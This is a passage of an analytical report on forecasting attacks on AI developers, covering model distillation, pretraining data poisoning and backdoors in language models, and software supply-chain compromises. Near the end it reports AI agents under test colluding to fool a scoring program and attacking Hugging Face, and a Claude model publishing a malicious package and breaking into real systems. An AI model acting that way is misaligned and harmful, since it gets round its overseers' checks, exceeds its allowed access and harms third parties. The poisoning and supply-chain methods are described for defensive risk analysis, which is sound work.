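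A direct test of the distilled data's effect would require training the same model twice, once with the data and once without it. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the base models, and that the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why forecasts of different routes depend on each other

CNAS lists three ways for China to make up for its shortage of computing power: getting more chips, industrial espionage and distillation. An adversary with enough money can choose among them, and will tend to take the cheapest one that meets its needs. Lambert thinks getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

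Suppose stolen weights would be worth $1 billion to an adversary, and an attempt to steal them costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of success. The expected gain is

0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million = $40 million

Suppose distillation is certain to work, costs $15 million and produces a model worth $80 million. The gain is $65 million, so the adversary distils. If better detection raises the cost of distillation to $50 million, the gain falls to $30 million and theft becomes the better choice, even though the security of the weights has not changed.

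A forecast of theft needs an assumption about how likely distillation is to stay cheap. For example, a forecaster might put the yearly chance of theft at 5% if distillation stays cheap and 15% if it doesn't. If the forecaster considers both outcomes equally likely, the overall forecast is 10%.

This reasoning works less well when different organisations control different routes. An AI company can buy tokens but may be unable to break into a data centre, while an intelligence service can attempt a theft whether or not companies are distilling. Distillation also has legal substitutes. According to the blog Interconnected, losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback for some Chinese developers, and a domestic data industry would grow to meet the demand.

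### Whether anyone forecast the campaigns

Researchers foresaw this kind of attack long before it became common. Tramèr and colleagues described the commercial motive in 2016, and RAND included distillation among its attack vectors in 2024. RAND gave a single operation by a criminal syndicate or a typical state group a 20–40% chance of success, which implies a 74–95% chance of at least one success if six companies each make one independent attempt. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor RAND predicted when campaigns would begin or how large they would become. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that he had expected the issue to fade.

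Whether a forecast of "model theft" came true depends on what counts as an incident:

| Definition of one incident | Count by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An outsider obtains a leading US model's weights | 0 confirmed |
| A campaign in Anthropic's February and June accounts | 4 |
| A company that the US agencies accuse of distillation | 6 |
| A fraudulent account in Anthropic's two accounts | About 49,000 |

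The first definition is narrow, and each one after it is broader. The incident monitor behind OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) records the September accusations against several companies as a single entry and describes the conduct as theft. If Musk's description of the industry is accurate, a definition that included all distillation of competitors' models would cover American companies too.

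Suppose someone said in early 2024 that there was a 20% chance of a Chinese company stealing a leading US model by the end of 2026. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Under the narrow definition of stealing, the forecast scores 0.2², or 0.04, as long as no secret theft comes to light. If distillation counts, it scores 0.8², or 0.64. The score therefore depends on a definition that the forecaster may never have written down.

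## How much data an attacker must poison

Developers pretrain large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so attackers could plant poisoned text there. Two sets of experiments, published in 2023 and 2025, undermined the assumption that poisoning the largest models this way is infeasible. Many researchers had assumed that attackers would have to control a fixed share of the training data, in which case the size of the datasets would protect the largest models.

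### A fixed share of a growing dataset

The assumption grew out of the way researchers reported their results. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker with 0.1% of the pretraining data could install several kinds of backdoor. The number of documents this implies is

documents = share × training tokens ÷ tokens per document

A common rule of thumb is that a developer makes the best use of its computing budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters then needs 260 billion tokens. To poison 0.1% of them, an attacker has to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 500 billion parameters, the attacker has to plant about six million documents.

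The 2024 experiments couldn't show whether the number of documents an attacker must poison grows in proportion to the training data or stays the same. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text. A given share of the data was therefore always the same number of documents.

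### Buying part of a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how large a share of a training dataset an outsider could control. They studied image datasets that list web addresses and captions, a format publishers use because they can't easily store or license billions of pictures. Each user of the dataset downloads the images separately from those addresses. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from the old addresses.

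An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000 the minimum shares were:

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
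| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 600 |

The small, old FaceScrub dataset looks the most exposed by share of images, but the big datasets are much cheaper to poison per image.

Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The altered images made up only 0.00025% of the dataset, but a model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. When the aim was to get a picture flagged as unsafe for work, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

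Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever is on each page when it is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, because the timing was predictable, an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Souly and colleagues cite a calculation that this would have poisoned about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, well above the 0.1% in the 2024 experiments. The real figure would probably be lower, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

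The maintainers of six image datasets responded to the warning by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, so that users can reject any that have changed. But website owners often resize or re-encode their pictures, which also changes the fingerprint. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer that insisted on a match would lose 62% of the available images, most of them harmless. Three large datasets published after the warning had no fingerprints.

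### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

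The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | 7,100 | 155,000 |
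| Documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their actual share of the data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

For this backdoor, the 0.1% assumption overstated how much data the attacker had to poison by a factor of 29 for the smallest model and 620 for the largest. If 250 documents were also enough for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the assumption would be too high by a factor of 24,000, but nobody has published such a test.

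Several controls support the result. To separate the effects of model size and data volume, the team trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned two finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

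One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The belief that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data failed differently from the forecasts for SHA-1, where attacks became cheaper over time. Installing a simple backdoor had probably never required a fixed share, but researchers had measured the attack as a percentage of the data, which made it look difficult.

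### Where the share still matters

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does need a large share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction ε of its training data is corrupted. The relative increase Δ roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

Both C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a is 1, halving the poisoned share halves the damage, and if a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. In either case, adding clean data protects the model, as previously assumed. A forecaster therefore has to consider the attacker's goal before deciding whether a bigger dataset is a defence.

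For backdoors, clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer only in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German words. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

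Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps the model link the hidden trait to the trigger. If every example has both the trigger and the same kind of task, the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that it is the trigger. Clean data also had this effect with harmful behaviour, though the effect was weaker. Training on examples of cheating on tests, paired with a prompt that asked for it, produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when the researchers replaced most of those examples with clean ones.

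These were small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poison closely. Still, developers who check data one batch at a time could miss this kind of attack. A developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that batch with clean data.

The attacker still needs a minimum number of examples, which can be well above 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a backdoor into a model with 4 billion parameters. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

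### More harmful behaviour takes more poison

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour and of little use to most attackers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result doesn't prove that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge this too. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and they didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

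Hu, Hu and colleagues tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run a program of the attacker's choice, and it survived all the later training.

| Backdoor | Largest model | Poisoned documents | Success |
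|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 13 billion parameters | 250 | At every model size |
| Harmful command after a rare string | 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Harmful command after a rare string | 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |
| Harmful command after an ordinary file path | 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts |

The agents' documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, so comparing tokens is fairer than comparing documents. The agents' 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. Even so, the agents' backdoor hardly worked, while the gibberish backdoor worked reliably.

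The percentages for the agents also make the attack look more reliable than it is, because Hu and colleagues gave an agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced a harmful command. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with an average chance of only 8% per attempt. That may be enough for an attacker whose trigger appears on thousands of machines. The last row is therefore the most worrying, because its trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur on a victim's computer without any action by the attacker.

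At the 0.1% dose, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% and then 93% in the larger ones. This suggests frontier models could be even more vulnerable, but they are far larger than any model in the experiment, and their developers often add a phase of training on high-quality data that the experiment left out. Every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so the study doesn't show whether the agent backdoor needs a fixed share or a fixed number, the same gap that left the original assumption untested.

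### Getting the text selected

Publishing a poisoned document doesn't put it into a training set. Developers discard most of the web, and the attacker doesn't know which pages they will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates the chance for comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. About 0.13% would end up in the final training data. On average, the attacker then has to post on

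250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

to get 250 documents in. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to one million pages and considers this possible with automated commenting. The 2,500 documents in the weakest agent attack would take about 1.9 million pages, and 500,000 documents would take 385 million. The selection process therefore stops some attacks by making them too large, even though it is a weak barrier to the simplest one.

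These averages treat each comment's chance of getting through as independent. In practice, a developer that notices one planted comment could write a rule that removes all similar ones, so an attacker may get either thousands of documents in or none. The paper found that the planted text didn't lower a page's score in quality filters. That isn't surprising, because these filters are designed to detect bad writing, not malicious intent. The most effective poison in the agent experiments read like ordinary technical prose.

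An attacker with access to a developer's suppliers doesn't have to rely on chance to get poisoned examples into the training data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate them, although researchers have studied this route less. One dishonest contractor could produce a thousand poisoned examples in a few weeks.

### Whether real attackers would bother

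Researchers who study attacks on AI have often assumed that attackers have more access than they do. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI, mostly at ordinary companies. About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, whereas 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review all let the attacker alter at least 10% of the training data. 48% of the respondents also said they fine-tuned models made by others, and their companies could inherit a backdoor from those models even if nobody tampered with the companies' own data.

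A broader objection is that real attackers don't use researchers' methods at all. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for attacks that use gradients, which are calculations of how to change an input to alter a model's output. They found none in the AI Incident Database. They also examined phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords) that had confused a security company's AI detector, and found that the phishers had used decades-old tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, though their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

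This evidence is about attempts to fool a finished model, so it applies only partly to poisoning. Buying a lapsed domain or posting comments requires no gradients, and criminals already buy old domains to spread malware. If attackers prefer simple methods, they might use the kind of poisoning attacks that now look feasible.

A stronger reason to expect few attacks is that a poisoner has to wait months for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it, and may never learn whether the attack worked. A criminal who wants to run code on engineers' computers can instead publish a malicious software package and see results within days. Poisoning suits a patient attacker who wants to reach many users of a model at once, which describes some states better than most criminals. It would become more attractive if companies let AI agents handle money or sensitive systems, because a working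 backdoor would then be worth more.

### How well real cases are established

Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks of the kind they had described by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was much less conclusive because three-quarters of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that had changed, and they could inspect only a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes. An attacker who altered a thousand images across many small sites could have escaped notice.

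There is some evidence of poisoning elsewhere. MITRE's catalogue lists at least one real incident, and Grosse and colleagues report that an earlier survey of theirs found cases in companies. Neither source shows that anyone has put a working backdoor into a leading language model.

Propaganda is harder to classify. Suppose a network of websites publishes thousands of false articles in the hope that chatbots will absorb them, and a chatbot later repeats one of their claims. It may have learned the claim in training, or it may have found the article through a web search while answering, which isn't data poisoning. An investigator could repeat the question with web search turned off and check whether the articles are in the training data. Even if they are, the chatbot may have learned the claim from another source. Proof that a network published the articles is therefore good evidence that it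 tried to poison the training data, but weak evidence that it succeeded.

Ordinary tests of a model's abilities don't show whether it has been poisoned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Forecasting from few confirmed incidents

When attacks are feasible but hard to detect, a forecaster should estimate how many succeed separately from how many become public. Suppose ten groups try to poison a leading model each year. Each has a 30% chance of getting enough text selected, and the resulting backdoor has a 20% chance of surviving later training. The expected number of backdoored models is

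10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 per year

If each successful attack has a 5% chance of becoming public, we would expect 0.03 confirmed cases per year, or one every 33 years. If successes are independent, the chance of at least one backdoored model in a year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, while the chance of at least one confirmed case is 3%.

The inputs are guesses, so the forecaster also needs a rule for changing them as evidence arrives. A simple one is

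new rate = (r × w + k) ÷ (w + d × T)

where r is the initial estimate of successful attacks per year, k is the number of confirmed cases in T years, and d is the chance that a success becomes public. The weight w says how many years of perfect observation the initial estimate is worth. With r = 0.6, w = 1 and three years of observation, the new estimates are:

| Chance that a success becomes public | No confirmed cases | One confirmed case |
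|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 per year | 1.39 per year |
| 50% | 0.24 per year | 0.64 per year |
| 100% | 0.15 per year | 0.40 per year |

Three years without a confirmed case barely change the forecast if detection is poor, but cut it by three-quarters if detection is perfect. When detection is poor, a single confirmed case more than doubles the forecast. A forecaster who is unsure how good detection is should work through several values of d, because d affects the forecast as much as the incidents do.

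Experiments can improve estimates of some of the other inputs before an attack occurs. A developer could plant harmless marked documents on the web and count how many reach its training data, or give its security team a deliberately backdoored model and see whether they find the trigger. Better detection would also increase the number of publicly confirmed cases, even if the number of successful attacks stayed the same. If the chance of discovery rose from 5% to 50%, there would be ten times as many confirmed cases.

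## Compromise of the software AI developers depend on

Supply-chain compromises leave better records than model poisoning or weight theft. A malicious package sits on a public index, where anyone can download and examine it, and the index logs when it was added and removed and how often people downloaded it. Forecasters can therefore count these incidents and measure how long they lasted, but only if someone noticed them.

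### Why AI development is exposed

A program that trains or runs a language model relies on many packages written by other people, and those packages rely on further packages. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that one compromise in the AI supply chain can affect otherwise independent organisations.

Developers also download finished models, and a model file can contain code as well as numbers. Pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can run code when someone opens the file. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, and a year later they were still finding models that used the same weakness, according to Smith and Ingram. Safer software only partly solves the problem. Keras, a popular framework, added a safe mode for loading models, but it still loads older files the unsafe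 way.

Many developers also depend on the same few suppliers. LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface, gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public index of Python software.

### The arithmetic of many dependencies

Suppose a company uses 500 packages, and each has an independent 0.02% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance of at least one compromise is

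1 − 0.9998^500 ≈ 9.5%

With 2,000 packages, it is 33%, so a company that uses many packages faces a substantial risk even when the risk from each one is negligible.

A compromised package harms the company only if the company installs the bad version. If each bad version stays available for two and a half hours and the company installs the latest versions once a day at a random time, it has about a 10% chance of installing any given bad version, and its yearly risk falls from 9.5% to about 1%. A company whose servers fetch the latest versions every half hour would install every bad version, so its yearly risk would stay at 9.5%.

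The same calculation gives a different picture for a whole industry, because developers share packages. Take 100 developers with 500 packages each, and assume that every compromise reaches all of a package's users:

| | No packages in common | The same 500 packages |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims per year | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Chance of at least one victim in a year | Over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| Chance that all 100 are victims in the same year | Practically zero | 9.5% |

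Each developer faces the same risk in both columns. But if the developers share all their packages, any compromise hits all of them, and there is a 37% chance that ten years pass without a victim. A forecaster who relied on the base rate from those years would conclude that the risk was close to zero.

### A short record

| Case | Attacker's apparent effort | Time to discovery or removal | Known harm |
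|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test builds, December 2022 | Registered a package name and wrote data-stealing code | 5 days | Collected files and login keys from some Linux users |
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Worked on the project for over two years | 33 days after the first bad release | Backdoor in mostly pre-release Linux systems |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Used a known flaw in the build process, then a stolen token | About 12 hours for the first bad version | Cryptocurrency mining on users' machines |
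| Hugging Face models, found in early 2025 | Uploaded malicious model files | Not known | Not known |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stole credentials through a compromised security tool | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report | Over 119,000 downloads of code that stole credentials |
| Mini Shai-Hulud worm, May 2026 | Built a worm that spread between packages | Within about a day | Stolen credentials and over 400 malicious versions |

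The PyTorch attack used a fake package called torchtriton. It affected only the nightly builds, which are test versions with the newest features, and the package's code ran only if a program explicitly loaded it. PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December, five days after people began installing it. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, so an attacker's motive may remain uncertain even when the incident is well documented.

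Ultralytics publishes an AI library with almost 60 million downloads. *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* describes how an attacker broke into the library's build process through a previously reported flaw. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours. Another appeared three and a half hours after the first was removed, and the attacker published two more directly to PyPI on 7 December. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had obtained the project's publishing token and had not used any flaw in PyPI. Removing a malicious package therefore doesn't end an attack if the attacker still has the credentials to publish another.

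### One stolen token leads to others

The LiteLLM case began with Trivy, a free scanner that companies run during automated builds to look for software flaws. A hacking group called TeamPCP stole one of Trivy's access tokens through a badly configured workflow. About three weeks later, on 19 March 2026, the group used the token to alter 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's plug-in for automated builds. According to Akamai, this appears to have given the group the secrets of every organisation that ran the plug-in before the tampering was discovered.

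LiteLLM's publishing token was among the stolen credentials. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates two malicious LiteLLM releases to 24 March and two of Telnyx, another Python package, to 27 March. Both packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them, and PyPI notes that attackers can use such credentials to compromise further packages. Attackers can repeat this for as long as each compromise yields new credentials.

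PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first bad release. LiteLLM was downloaded 119,000 times in that period, but one company's build servers may download a package many times a day, so the number of victims can't be read from the download count. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM's installs fetched whatever version was newest. The rest were protected because they specified a version.

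On 11 May TeamPCP released a worm that published over 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that the official Python and JavaScript packages of the French AI developer Mistral AI were among them. The worm stole keys to cloud accounts and code repositories. Walton's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) reports that it also planted itself in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to survive a restart.

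OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts. It said the attack had taken some material from its code repositories but affected no other information or code, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). An attack on public packages has therefore reached the internal systems of a leading AI developer, although there is no sign that it got near the model weights.

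These attacks also cast doubt on the 0.02% in the calculation above, which implies that attackers compromise about two of every 10,000 packages in a year. A single group compromised 172 packages in five hours. Many of those packages came from the same few publishers, so the compromises were not independent. A better model would estimate how often campaigns occur and how many packages each one compromises.

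Attackers also adapt to defences. In April PyPI advised projects to replace long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones, which a thief has to use at once. In May, by Walton's account, the worm took over projects' build workflows and used them to produce valid tokens. Short-lived tokens still protect against someone who finds an old token, but they do much less against an attacker who controls the workflow that requests them.

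### What patience buys

Most AI developers have never chosen to install XZ Utils, a compression tool, but several versions of Linux use part of it in the program that handles remote logins. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how an attacker using the name Jia Tan gained control of it. Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement in October 2021 and then many more. Other accounts, probably fake, complained to the project's unpaid maintainer about slow progress and urged him to hand over responsibility. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

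The attacker added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data. On an affected server, it let the attacker run any command without logging in. For an attacker who wanted model weights, this would have been far more useful than a few hours of stolen credentials, because it could have given access to a great many servers and a choice of which to target.

The effort took about 28 months. If one person worked on it full time for $100,000 a year, the rate implied by RAND's OC4 budget, it cost about $230,000. A criminal syndicate (OC3) could afford that, but RAND allots OC3 operations only several months and OC5 operations alone get years. Money, people and time increase together across RAND's classes, so an attacker who spends little money over several years doesn't fit well in any of them. The OC4 budget of $10 million would pay for about 40 such efforts.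 If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%.

Waiting is also risky for an attacker, because the target can change in the meantime. On 29 February 2024 a programmer proposed a change to another part of Linux that would have removed the link the backdoor relied on. The timeline includes a suggestion that this made the attacker hurry. If unrelated changes had a 3% chance of ruining such a plan each month, the plan would have a 43% chance of surviving 28 months.

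Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor because remote logins had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3, and wrote that he was not a security researcher. The LiteLLM attack was discovered because a bug made the attackers' code start endless copies of itself and crash a machine. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed the attack without the bug.

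PyPI gives more credit to its users, 13 of whom reported the package. Even so, attackers' mistakes contributed to two of the best-known discoveries, which suggests that the record is incomplete. If half of all well-hidden backdoors cause visible trouble and only those are found, there is one undiscovered backdoor for each one found.

### Waiting before installing

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", which means refusing any version that is less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the bad versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Ultralytics, all of which disappeared within a day. It would not have been enough against the XZ Utils backdoor, and it would have blocked the fake PyTorch package for only the first three of the five days it was available.

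The benefit may also shrink as more companies adopt the rule. Researchers who scan new packages would still find some attacks during the three days, but fewer users would install the packages and encounter problems. A flaw like the one that exposed the LiteLLM malware might then go unnoticed until the cooldown ended.

### Which attackers can do this

Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible for every class of attacker, even OC1, the least capable. Two past attacks fit this rating. Registering the fake PyTorch package's name cost almost nothing, and the Ultralytics attacker used a flaw that was already public. Attackers could use the same route to steal either model weights or ideas.

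The experts considered hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers to compromise, because they lack the necessary physical access or contacts with manufacturers. The report's examples are attacks by states. In one, American spies reportedly intercepted network equipment bound for Syria's telecommunications company, planted malicious software in it and sent it on.

A feasibility score doesn't distinguish between getting into some company and getting into a particular one. An amateur who publishes a malicious package reaches whoever installs it. To reach a chosen AI developer, an attacker has to find out what software that developer uses, compromise it, and then get from an engineer's machine or a build server to something valuable. If an attack on a popular package has a 30% chance of reaching a given developer and a 2% chance of leading from there to the model weights, the chance of theft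 is 0.6%. Twenty such attacks in a year would still add up to an 11% chance.

### What vulnerability counts predict

Public databases recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

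The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady at 1.4%, so the number exploited has doubled along with the total. In 2025 that share came to less than 700 flaws, whereas 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Some of the flaws recorded in 2026 may also be exploited later, which would raise the share.

The number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of how insecure software is. A flaw that AI finds in 2026 may have been in the code for a decade, and recording it gives the maintainers a chance to fix it. A rise in recorded flaws could make software safer in the long run, provided companies install the fixes before attackers use the published details.

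The count also doesn't predict how many packages attackers will compromise. LiteLLM's attackers published their code with a stolen token, and XZ Utils' attacker had permission to change the code. Nobody could have predicted either attack from a database of flaws in packages. The count does predict the work of fixing flaws. If a company's software contains 500 of the recorded flaws, attackers will exploit about seven of them somewhere, and the company won't know in advance which ones. It has to install fixes quickly, which conflicts with the advice to wait three days. PyPI suggests exempting security fixes from the wait, but that gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious version as a security fix.

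### When the attacker is an AI under test

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated through an internal store of software packages. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored their answers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

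Two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are approximate. Their investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that followed the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 carried out a real supply-chain attack during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to break into a fictional company and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It published a malicious package on PyPI that it expected the fictional company to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had never heard of, and Claude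 used credentials from that system to get into the company's infrastructure.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incident mainly on the faulty set-up. In September, it concluded that the model had explained away good evidence that its surroundings were real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt at concealment. The change matters to forecasters because better isolation would end such incidents if a faulty set-up were the whole cause, but a reckless model could cause harm wherever it has a connection.

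### Whether the classes can be extended

Threat models usually list people and organisations. Thapa and colleagues, for example, list opportunists, insiders, criminals, hacktivists and state-sponsored groups. None of these describes an AI agent that nobody has sent. RAND's classes look more promising, because they describe operations rather than organisations:

| RAND's measure | Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Claude's malicious package |
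|---|---|---|
| People | None (about 700 agents) | None (one agent) |
| Time | About two days | Between 10 and 34 hours |
| Budget for the attack | None | None |
| What they started with | Computing power and software from OpenAI | Computing power and an accidental internet connection |

Both attacks fall below OC1 in time and budget, but the Hugging Face attack exceeds OC4 in number of attackers. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models got out of their test environment with a zero-day, which RAND's experts thought an OC1 attacker was unlikely to find. The agents had no budget of their own, but they used computing power that an outside attacker would have had to buy. Claude tried to get money to pay for a phone number and, when it failed, found a free email service that didn't need one.

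A forecaster could treat such agents as insiders, whom RAND puts in OC3. This works well for defence, because an agent inside a developer's systems has access that an outsider would have to steal, and limits on what any one employee can do would also restrict an agent. It works less well for predicting how often attacks occur. A human insider may hold a grudge or take a bribe, and may fear prison. An agent pursuing a better test score doesn't respond to the price of weights or the threat of prosecution, so weighing an attack's gains and risks doesn't help predict whether the agent will attempt it.

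The better approach is to keep RAND's classes for capability and replace the number of attackers with the number of times a company runs its agents:

expected incidents = runs × chance of a way out × chance that the agent attacks × chance of success

Anthropic's July review gives a rough starting point. It covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in six Claude broke into real systems, or about one run in 23,500. This rate partly combines the first two chances after "runs" because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had a working connection. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so the six are closer to three independent incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among runs that the review had missed.

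The chance that an agent attacks also varies between models. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to hack anything and extra safeguards are running. A rate measured in hacking tests would therefore greatly overstate the risk per run in ordinary use. But companies run agents far more often in ordinary work than in tests. If the rate in ordinary work were a thousand times lower than in tests, at one in 23.5 million runs, a billion runs would still produce about 43 break-ins.

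## A Delphi study of attacks carried out with AI

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine numerical models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. The victims include small businesses, banks and electricity companies, but none is an AI developer. The study is still relevant to forecasting attacks on AI systems because many of the same attackers also threaten AI developers. It is the most detailed published attempt to estimate how much AI adds to what attackers can do.

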